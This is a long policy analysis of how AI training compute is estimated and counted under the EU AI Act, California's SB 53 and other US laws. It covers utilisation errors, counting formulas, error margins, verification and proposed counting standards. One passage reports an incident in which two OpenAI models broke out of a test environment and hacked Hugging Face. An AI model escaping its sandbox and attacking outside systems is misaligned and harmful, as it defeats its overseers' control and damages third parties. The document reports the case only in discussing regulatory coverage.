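| Includes idle hours, at 10% of the total | 6.7 × 10^25 | 1.11 times |
| Guesses 30% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 | 0.75 times |

Outsiders can easily make the mistake of leaving out utilisation, since they may know the number of chips and the length of the run but not what fraction of peak speed the chips reached. Their estimate is still useful as an upper limit, because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

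The 8-bit error comes from reading the wrong line of a data sheet. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its data sheet lists a peak for each. Clark's figure of about 2,000 trillion operations per second is the 8-bit peak, which would be wrong for this run. Some data sheets also list a faster speed that assumes many of the model's weights are zero. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide, warns that this speed applies only to running a finished model.

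Recomputation can inflate a compute estimate because "utilisation" has two meanings. *Model* utilisation counts only the operations that training needs, six per parameter per token, while *hardware* utilisation counts every operation the chips perform. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, the chips perform eight operations instead of six, so a run with 40% model utilisation has 53% hardware utilisation. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, but its formula uses the average "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. A provider that took the figure from its monitoring software could overstate its total by a third.

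Breakdowns are frequent in large clusters but usually have little effect on the estimate. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues report a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in clusters of 100,000 chips. During the training of Llama 3, failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Idle time matters more when an estimator takes the hours from a bill and the utilisation from an uninterrupted stretch of training. The Commission's formula avoids this mismatch by averaging utilisation over the whole period of use.

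Restarts are harder to deal with, because the usage records don't separate the operations lost in a failure from the work that survived.

### Guessing utilisation

An estimate based on exact chip-hours can still be far off, because it also depends on utilisation. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, which would put this run between 3.0 × 10^25 and 9.0 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives a narrower range of 30% to 50% for large runs. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, while Epoch AI's 2022 guide suggests 30% for large language models.

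There is little data to show how much the method of estimation changes the total. Epoch AI found utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

Developers can measure their own utilisation, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty, as one example shows. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applied the Commission's hardware formula to a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B. It used a separate utilisation figure for each kind of training, from 35% in one stage of reinforcement learning to 85% in continued pre-training. The total for the larger model was 4.6 × 10^23 operations. A flat 30% would have given 2.1 × 10^23, less than half as much.

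The 85% is surprisingly high. According to Epoch AI's guide, anything above 75% is very unlikely even on a single chip, where no network slows the work. The figure may include recomputation, or it may measure the share of time the chips were busy rather than how many useful operations they performed. At 50%, that stage would have taken 1.5 × 10^23 operations instead of 2.5 × 10^23.

Chen and colleagues also measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied the measurements to the larger one. For the longer stage of reinforcement learning, they put utilisation at 56%, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 44% of their compute total, so the least certain inputs affect a large part of it.

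### Mistakes with the formula

The formula based on the model's design, 6 × parameters × training tokens, doesn't use utilisation. Its errors come from a wrong parameter count, token count or multiplier.

Estimators are most likely to get the parameter count wrong for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. The invented model has 400 billion active parameters. If it had 2 trillion in total, an estimator who used the total would get 3.0 × 10^26 operations, five times the correct number. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, so the same mistake would multiply its compute estimate by about 23.

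The Commission's annex uses the model's total parameter count in this formula, but offers the formula only for some dense models. For other designs, a provider can multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben et al. and Epoch AI count only active parameters.

The token count has to include repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Counting each token once would make the estimate of its training compute 164 times too small.

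Long texts add work that the formula leaves out. For each token, a language model also compares that token with others in the text, a step called attention, and the number of comparisons grows with the text's length. In a standard design, this adds a share of roughly

text length in tokens ÷ (12 × width of the model's layers)

For a model whose layers are 16,000 numbers wide, the extra work adds at most about 4% when texts are 8,000 tokens long, but up to 68% when they are 131,000 tokens long.

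Developers have usually done only a small part of training on long texts. Erben and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is about 6% too low. The error would grow if developers trained more on long documents or long chains of reasoning.

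The Commission's test for when providers can ignore this effect appears to contain an error. A footnote in the annex compares a twelfth of the text length with the model's number of parameters, but it should use the width of the model's layers, which is a far smaller number. Read literally, the footnote would let providers ignore the effect for practically any modern language model, however long its training texts were.

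In reinforcement learning, the multiplier of six is often wrong because much of the computation goes into generating tokens, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the invented model generates 10 trillion tokens in its attempts at tasks, and the developer trains it on 2 trillion of them.

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Two per parameter for all 10 trillion tokens, plus six for the 2 trillion used in training | 1.28 × 10^25 |
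| Six per parameter for all 10 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Six per parameter for only the 2 trillion used in training | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The shortcuts give totals that differ by a factor of five, and the correct figure lies between them. Hardware records would cover generation and training together, but applying the utilisation rate from pre-training to them would probably overestimate the total, because chips generating text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

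The multiplier also changes when a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the software doesn't calculate how to adjust it.

The total also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and Epoch AI notes that some researchers and some measuring software count the pair as one operation. Chipmakers normally count it as two, as the formula does. Counting it as one would cut the invented run's total to 3.0 × 10^25 operations.

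Profilers, which are programs that count operations automatically, are not yet a reliable way to avoid these problems. Epoch AI tried several for its 2022 guide. They worked for the forward pass, but most gave wrong results when the backward pass was included.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods using 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's data. On average, the higher estimate was about 1.4 times the lower one, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Elsewhere in the study, they give the maximum difference as a factor of two, citing Epoch AI's 2022 guide. But the guide compared only a few models, and the largest gap was 1.7 times. The wide spread in the newer data suggests that some pairs differed by more than a factor of two.

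The study recommends that providers report both estimates and that regulators use an average of the two. Its main text proposes the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), while its annex proposes the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters. For estimates of 6.0 × 10^25 and 8.0 × 10^25, for example, both averages are about 6.9 × 10^25.

Averaging the two estimates is a poor way to handle an error that someone could find. If the higher estimate includes recomputation and the lower one doesn't, the average counts about half of it, which no rule calls for. The stronger reason to ask for both estimates is that a large gap would prompt the developer to look for a mistake.

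The estimates can also agree without confirming each other. A developer normally calculates model utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the parameter count, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. When that utilisation goes into the hardware formula, the chips, the time and the peak speed cancel, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. Any mistake in the parameter count then appears in both estimates.

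Epoch AI prefers the formula when it has enough information, because an outsider who uses hardware records usually has to guess utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware records for regulation. These records work for any training technique and reveal less about a model's design.

That recommendation fits a broad counting rule better than the EU's. When several processes share a chip, usage records can't show which process performed which operations. A provider that wants to leave out the training of a reward model, as the EU allows, must therefore run it on separate chips or calculate its share with the formula.

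### The EU's 30% margin

The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. This margin covers all sources of error combined. Providers must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

Because the 30% applies to the reported number rather than the true one, the range of acceptable reports is lopsided:

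true total ÷ 1.3 ≤ reported total ≤ true total ÷ 0.7

A provider whose model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations to train could report anything from about 8.1 × 10^25 (23% below the true total) to 1.5 × 10^26 (43% above it).

For the hypothetical pre-training run, the margin allows estimates from 4.6 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^25. An estimate that included recomputation or some idle time would still fall within this range. Guessing 30% utilisation would put the estimate just outside it, and using the wrong peak speed would put it far outside.

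The average gap that Erben and colleagues found between estimates is close to the limit. If the lower estimate is correct and a provider reports one 1.4 times as high, the error is 29% of the reported figure, which is within the limit. If the higher estimate is correct and the provider reports the lower, the error is 40%, which exceeds it. The 5% margin in the AI Office's consultation paper would have been much harder to meet, and even the simple formula for Llama 3.1 would have failed to meet it.

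The margin matters most near the threshold. A model that actually took 1.05 × 10^25 operations could have a reported total of 8.1 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The margin doesn't entitle a provider to pick the lowest number in the range, because the Commission asks for the provider's best judgement. But the annex doesn't cover the case where an honest estimate is below the threshold and the true total is above it. Article 51(2) has no margin, so the presumption of systemic risk would probably apply from the time the model actually crossed the threshold.

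The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act state no tolerance, so a developer that carefully estimates 9.0 × 10^25 has no margin to rely on if a court later finds that the total was 1.1 × 10^26. The same estimate would be acceptable in the EU, because the true figure is 22% above it, which is within the EU's tolerance.

California's law sets no standard of accuracy for compute estimates, which also makes a bad estimate harder to reject. A developer that assumed 30% utilisation when its chips achieved 40% would understate its total by a quarter, but the attorney general would have to prove that the true total was above the threshold.

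### Should low-precision operations count the same?

Developers can train with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits makes the arithmetic less precise but typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The main argument for counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, is that precision makes little difference to the finished model. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If the count is meant to indicate capability, giving the 32-bit model twice the total would be misleading. Equal counting also means regulators don't have to set a weight for every new number format.

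However, counting operations equally regardless of numerical precision weakens the link between operations and cost. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours in a 16-bit format and 35 million in an 8-bit one. A developer that switches to 8-bit training therefore reaches the threshold for about half the money, although the threshold is partly meant to keep smaller developers out of scope.

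For formats now in common use, the argument from capability seems stronger, because a law meant to measure cost could do so directly. That argument weakens as the number of bits approaches one. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, and suggest that the formula's multiplier could fall from 6 to as low as 0.16. With that multiplier, the invented run would take 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is well below the EU's threshold instead of six times the threshold.

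The 0.16 figure comes from comparing the energy that operations use, not from counting them. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication but is still one operation. Applying the figure would weight operations by energy, which conflicts with the rule that all operations count equally.

An 8-bit number can be either an integer or a floating-point number. The American state laws count operations on both. The AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on precision doesn't mention integers. On a literal reading, a model trained entirely with integer arithmetic would have a total of zero in the EU. A court would probably resist that result, but the Commission could rule it out with one sentence in the annex.

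Even if operations in every number format count equally, an estimator still needs to know which format the developer used, because the hardware formula relies on the chip's peak speed in that format. When a chip runs work in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format. They accept that this may overstate the total. If most of the work on an H100 were in 16 bits, the estimate could be nearly twice the true total.

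### Checking a declared total from outside

Regulators currently depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares three jurisdictions including the EU and the United States, finds that none has an independent technical way to verify those figures.

The easiest check Erben and colleagues propose is to compare a provider's two estimates with each other and with its other disclosures. The AI Act already requires providers to document training time and energy use, and the Commission can request more information. A regulator could use the energy figures to make a third estimate of the chip-hours.

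This would catch careless mistakes more easily than fraud, since a provider could invent a consistent set of numbers. The study suggests treating estimates more than ten times apart as evidence of non-compliance, which is a very loose test. A developer could declare 9 × 10^24 operations using the formula while its hardware records indicated 6 × 10^25, and still pass because the two figures differ by less than a factor of seven. Regulators could reasonably ask for an explanation when estimates differ by a factor of two or three.

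Cloud companies could provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. For the invented run, those records would show about 42 million H100-hours. At the usual range of utilisation, that would be 3.0 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^25 operations, which would be enough to establish that the run was above the EU's threshold. But the records could not settle a close case, and they would also include any other work the customer did on the same chips.

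This approach has practical limits too. A developer can split its training between cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or are closely tied to the company that does. Erben and colleagues estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need foreign governments' help or the companies' consent. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support the developer's declaration.

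A regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI does this when it knows little else about a model. It fits curves to the scores of models with known training compute, then finds the amount of compute that matches the model's scores. A model that scores unusually well for its declared compute might deserve a closer look. But better training methods or distillation from a stronger model would produce the same pattern without any false reporting.

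Outside estimates are too imprecise to decide a case near a threshold. Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of about 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction. Even a confident estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval of about 2.0 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Regulators would need access to the hardware to verify compute totals with more certainty. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips log their own activity and regulators inspect the logs and track chip sales, but the technology was not available when they wrote in 2025. Employees are a more immediate source of evidence, since an engineer who worked on a training run may know that its declared total is wrong. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

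## What does the difference change for developers and regulators?

Most AI developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed each threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. Its estimates exceed 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). The data stop in mid-2025, so the current numbers are almost certainly higher.

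### How many models are close to a threshold?

Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models, and six of those figures are 1.2 × 10^25 or lower. The European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer whose model really took that much compute could submit an acceptable estimate below the EU's threshold.

The highest estimate below the American threshold of 10^26 was 6.4 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would have needed 56% more compute to reach the threshold, while private synthetic data adds only 24% to the narrow Californian total for the invented model. On these estimates, the choice of counting rule could have changed a model's status in Europe in 2025 but would probably not have done so in the United States. The estimates are rough, however. Epoch AI inferred some of them from test scores, and that method was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tried on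 models with known totals.

Forecasts from 2025 predicted that the number of models above each threshold would grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

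Epoch AI's projection leaves out some models that the laws may cover. It counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, as one because R1 didn't start with a new pre-training run. The EU would also count them as one, since the same company made both. But if an outside firm had done the extra training and passed the one-third limit, the EU would count two models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

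Epoch AI's central forecast assumed that the compute in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, which is a reason to doubt that the number of models above that threshold is rising as fast as predicted. Some of the models below it advanced the frontier, and many "used considerably less", according to a passage that backslashN quotes. Kaplan added that public estimates have typically been too high.

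According to Kaplan's statement, many of a leading company's models fall below the American threshold of 10^26, and a broader count could put some of them above it. If all frontier models were far above the threshold, developers could ignore most of the differences between counting rules. With the invented model's proportions, adding private synthetic data would push any model with a narrow total between 8.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 over the threshold. If a developer used as much compute to generate private data as it did for all its training, the range would start at 5 × 10^25.

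A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would stay below the threshold on either assumption. Kaplan gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell how many are close enough to the threshold for the rule to matter.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is also consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer in California regardless of how it counts training compute for its other models. That count would still determine which of those models need their own transparency reports.

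### Who has to care about the count?

For a company like xAI, the choice of rule mostly affects bookkeeping. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's training compute was 4.6 times the American threshold and 46 times the European one, and no plausible exclusion would bring it below either. Such a company's status as a frontier developer is settled, though it could still have smaller models near a threshold.

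The difference matters more for a developer whose largest model is just below a threshold. In California, one disputed batch of synthetic data could determine whether the developer has any duties under SB 53. The developer could accept the broader count and comply, or rely on the narrower one and keep a legal opinion on file. It could also cut reinforcement learning short to stay below the threshold on both counts. The law would then limit how much the developer trains its model, although the legislature set no such limit.

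Firms that modify other companies' models need to know how much compute went into training the original. In the EU, a modifier that knows the full total can use more compute on its changes before it becomes a provider. But the AI Act requires developers to tell downstream firms the model's parameter count, not its training compute. The modifier can roughly estimate the pre-training compute, but has to ask the original developer for anything more.

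In the American states, a developer that modifies an existing model might know how much compute was used to train the original and still not know whether it counts as a frontier developer itself. A cautious one would therefore spend more on legal advice than on measuring compute.

### When revenue or a regulator's decision matters more

California's law requires every frontier developer to report serious safety incidents to the state and, as the National Law Review explains, to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California Department of Technology, a developer is large if its gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

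Under SB 53, a start-up with $50 million in revenue takes on fairly light duties when it crosses 10^26 operations, and the Attorney General can't seek penalties from it. The heavier duties also depend on a revenue test, which counts revenue from any source. A large retailer that trained a frontier model as a side project would meet that test before training began, so the compute count alone would determine whether the heavier duties applied.

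The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, but a provider just under the 10^25 threshold can't be sure of avoiding the duties, because the Commission can designate models below it, for example because of their capabilities or number of users. It is uncertain how often the Commission will use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal Commission note, lists systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had moved down its agenda.

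The count could also become less important in California. In November 2026, the state released recommendations from its Government Operations Agency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted those standards without a compute test, developers below 10^26 would have to meet them too. The recommendations aren't law, and who a frontier AI law should cover is still one of the early design choices that the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) identifies for California.

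### What developers must do with the number

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that its model will meet it, and include the information that demonstrates this. A developer that budgets 2 × 10^25 operations for a pre-training run may therefore have to notify before the run starts. It can argue in the notice that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must notify either way.

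The AI Act allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, so the records a provider must keep of its compute estimate could later help it show that it estimated carefully and was not negligent. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request is a separate ground for a fine, so a provider that meets its safety duties can still be fined if it gives a wrong compute figure in such a response.

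California lets developers determine for themselves whether their models exceed the compute threshold. A developer that concludes its model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and is therefore below the threshold, doesn't have to send the state that figure or an explanation. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois wouldn't provide this information either, because a developer that believes it is below the threshold wouldn't file one.

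| Question | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer notify the government when its model crosses the threshold? | Yes, within two weeks | No | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| Must it report its compute total? | Yes, as part of showing that the model meets the threshold | No | Only if the agency asks for it |
| Must it document its counting method? | Yes | No | Not under the statutes |
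| Can it deny coverage without telling anyone? | Yes, but the Commission can demand its records | Yes | Yes |

When a company publishes no transparency report for a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken California's law or correctly decided that the model is too small. Before Kaplan's disclosure, many would have guessed wrongly about Claude.

A dispute over a July 2026 incident illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California says the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has blamed the 10^26 compute threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese news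 site 凤凰网.

McCandlish may be right, but SB 53's reporting duty also depends on the type of harm, and the state could have been referring to that test. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. Without knowing how much compute was used to train that model, nobody outside the company can check whether a different counting rule would have changed the result.

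Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases publicly. On that view, a developer would need to track the training compute of its large research models as well as its products.

### The work of keeping several counts

A developer covered by both EU and US rules can measure its training compute once, but it must keep records detailed enough to calculate the total under each.

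| Record | Why the EU needs it | Why the US states may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in each computing job, with its purpose | To separate training from excluded research | To separate the model's training from other work |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | It counts | It may count |
| Whether a dataset is public | Generating public data doesn't count | The laws don't mention this distinction |
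| Compute behind reused weights | It counts | It counts if the developer modifies a preceding model |
| Forecasts of the final total | The notification period can start before training ends | In California and New York, intended compute can make a firm a frontier developer |

The EU's annex has no rule for dividing the compute spent on generating a dataset among the models that use it. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^24 operations on generating a private dataset and uses it in five models. The natural reading is that each model's total includes all of that compute. The developer then needs to link the dataset's compute records to every model that uses it, perhaps years later. If one model trains on only a tenth of the data, the Commission's example about discarded samples suggests that the whole amount might still count, but that example concerns selecting the best samples rather than sharing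 a dataset between models.

A developer that didn't record how it trained a model in 2023 may have to reconstruct the model's training compute from cloud bills before it can reuse the weights. Lawyers then have to decide which of that compute counts in each jurisdiction, and revisit that decision when a regulator issues guidance.

Forecasts also need regular updates because reinforcement learning has no natural end. Suppose a developer expects a model to take 9 × 10^24 operations, then extends its reinforcement learning by 2 × 10^24 because the model's scores are still improving. That decision pushes the expected total over the EU's threshold and starts the two-week notification period. The engineers who make it therefore need a way to alert the compliance team.

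### Is this expensive?

The evidence on the burden to developers consists mostly of assertions. The European Commission maintains that providers can estimate training compute fairly easily, but its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act doesn't estimate the cost of this work, because lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later. McCandlish said that publishing Anthropic's compute information would hurt the company competitively, but that the issue had become important enough to justify doing so. Reporting the information confidentially to a regulator would reduce that harm.

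Keeping and reviewing the counts is a heavier burden on smaller developers, because much of the work costs the same whatever the size of the model. As a guess, it might take three specialists, at a total cost of $1 million a year. At Clark's prices, that would add about 1% to the $104 million cost of training a model at the American threshold, and about 10% to the roughly $10 million cost at the European threshold.

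Even this probably overstates the burden. Large developers already track their chips closely because computing is one of their biggest expenses. Anthropic could not have published its breakdown of research compute without some system for sorting jobs by purpose. Adding a label for the stage of training would be a modest change, and developers could then calculate the EU total and the competing Californian totals by summing different entries in the same log.

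Meeting the duties that follow from crossing a threshold probably costs far more than keeping a spreadsheet that assigns training jobs to categories. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect it from theft. Those tasks need specialist staff and computing power for as long as the model is on the market.

A single log can't fill gaps in old records, reveal another firm's compute, or settle what "material modifications" means in California. But a developer can avoid much of the legal argument by using the broadest plausible count and treating itself as covered. For a company that already has a frontier model in California, this may mean little more than another transparency report. The choice is less attractive for a company with more than $500 million in revenue and no other frontier models, because it would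 take on the full set of duties to avoid a dispute about synthetic data. Developers that modify existing models and firms just below a threshold therefore have the strongest grounds for complaint about inconsistent rules, while the largest developers have fairly weak ones.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have finished preparing, including by checking whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

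Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, so the compute count matters early in the process. If a provider has wrongly put its model's training compute below 10^25 and the Commission hasn't designated the model, the provider may get only the shorter set of questions. The office could also learn of such an error through its whistleblower tool or its channel for complaints from companies that build on the models.

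Stan reports that the office's unit responsible for the new powers had 36 staff in July. That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 would mean roughly three to eight models per person. That ratio exaggerates the caseload, because some of the models will be obsolete by then and one provider may have several. Still, a unit of this size can't reconstruct the training history of every model near the threshold, so it will have to accept most developers' figures.

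Governor Newsom has signed two bills that may give California outside help with checking compliance. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors. An auditor checking whether a company complies with SB 53 would first have to establish that the law covers the company, which could require examining its compute records. As the Governor describes them, neither bill provides a rule for what compute to count.

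### Is the EU's threshold out of date?

Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold because the number of models is growing (Bertuzzi, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. At the time, the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although its internal priorities for 2026 included a review. As of December, the threshold is still 10^25.

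One argument for raising the compute threshold is that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that was among the best in 2023 may be ordinary now, and its provider gains little by showing the AI Office that it has managed risks that many newer models also pose. A higher threshold would let a small staff concentrate on fewer models. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should update compute thresholds as technology and markets change.

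Frontier models have improved through better methods as well as larger training runs, so a threshold that rises in line with the largest runs could leave out models that have become more capable without a matching increase in compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction error after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Epoch AI's compute estimates for versions 3.5 and 3.7 are also almost equal.

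Much would depend on how far the Commission raised the threshold. Raising it to 3 × 10^25 would have excluded 13 of the 25 models with a figure on Epoch AI's list and kept most of the stronger ones, while raising it to 10^26 would have excluded 23. After Kaplan's disclosure, the larger increase looks hard to defend even on a purely relative test, because it could end the presumption of systemic risk for Claude models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

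Anthropic wants American law to lower its compute threshold. McCandlish said the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. He said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. Outsiders can't verify that comparison without the competitors' training-compute totals.

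If either side adopted the other's threshold, the difference in counting rules would become more visible, because it would be the only reason a model like the invented one was covered in one place and not the other. At present, a developer can attribute most differences in coverage to the tenfold gap between the thresholds.

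## What common counting methods have been proposed?

The main candidates for a common way to count training compute are an industry group's brief, a set of principles by academic and non-profit researchers, and the annex to the European Commission's guidelines. For the invented model, the broadest method gives a total 3.6 times as high as the narrowest.

### The industry's brief

The oldest proposal is the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which makes seven recommendations. The Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. Its *Publications* page dates the brief 2 May 2024, eighteen days before the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. The brief refers to "expert consensus", but some large developers, including xAI, are not members of the Forum.

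The group recommends counting every numerical operation equally, regardless of its precision or whether it uses integers or floating-point numbers. Under the brief, developers would leave out recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. They would also leave out discarded versions and branches, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them.

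The brief also covers models built from several parts. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result as a whole, the result is one model and all the compute counts toward its total. If a chat model merely runs alongside a separate safety filter, each has its own total. The brief doesn't address averaging the weights of several models without further training.

Developers could estimate total training compute from either the model's design or hardware records. The Frontier Model Forum considers the design-based formula more precise and often preferable. Its version of the hardware method overstates the total because it leaves out utilisation, but the group suggests it for initial assessments. A developer whose hardware estimate for all its training is 5 × 10^25 operations can be confident that the actual total is below 10^26.

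Developers could also ignore minor operations, such as those that choose which part of a mixture-of-experts network to use, if omitting them all changes the total by less than 5%. The EU's 30% margin is wider and isn't limited to omissions.

Developers often make several versions of one foundation model, and the group's last recommendation is that they report only the best version in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could choose the best one by benchmarks or by overall judgement. This would avoid a lot of repeated work, but the group acknowledges that versions can differ in kind as well as in quality. The version with the highest general scores may not contain the most knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

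The brief doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models. These omissions mattered less when it appeared, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, because pre-training still took most of the compute. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed no later brief on measuring compute. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, AI security and safety frameworks.

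### Seven principles for counting what developers spend

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, February 2025) argues that the industry's brief would let developers leave out large parts of their work. Casper is at MIT, Bailey is at Stanford University, and Schreier is at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and funds Casper and Bailey. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and isn't about any particular law.

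One proposal is that a developer should count all the compute and technical costs it expends in developing a model. The total would include data curation and the training of teacher models, because both contribute to the finished model's capability. It would also include abandoned branches. A developer may train several versions and keep the best, and the proposal treats the rejected versions as an integral part of that process.

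Casper and colleagues discuss recomputation only briefly, listing its exclusion among the industry guidelines that would create loopholes. They apply the same reasoning to multiplications by zero, which occur when training software temporarily switches off parts of a network. The chips perform these operations even though the model could in theory do without them.

Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They object that this figure leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that served as a teacher for V3. But the released version of R1 was itself built on V3, and the paper has no rule for counting such overlaps. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training for the related R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. If the same is true of R1, adding all of R1's compute to V3's would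 give 2.2 times V3's pre-training compute, while counting the shared pre-training once would give 1.2 times.

Developers would leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they obtain free from others. This is partly because nobody may know how much compute went into an old dataset, and partly because anyone can already use these resources, so they set a minimum level of capability that is available without effort. Resources that a developer buys would still count. Anything the same developer had released openly shortly before starting work on the model, for example in the previous six months, might also count. Otherwise the developer could release a half-finished model and drop its compute from the total.

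Casper and colleagues would also let developers leave out of the count any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national security risks. They don't want it to discourage these precautions. The exemption would not apply if the work also made the model more capable, and the developer would need a justification that an auditor could check.

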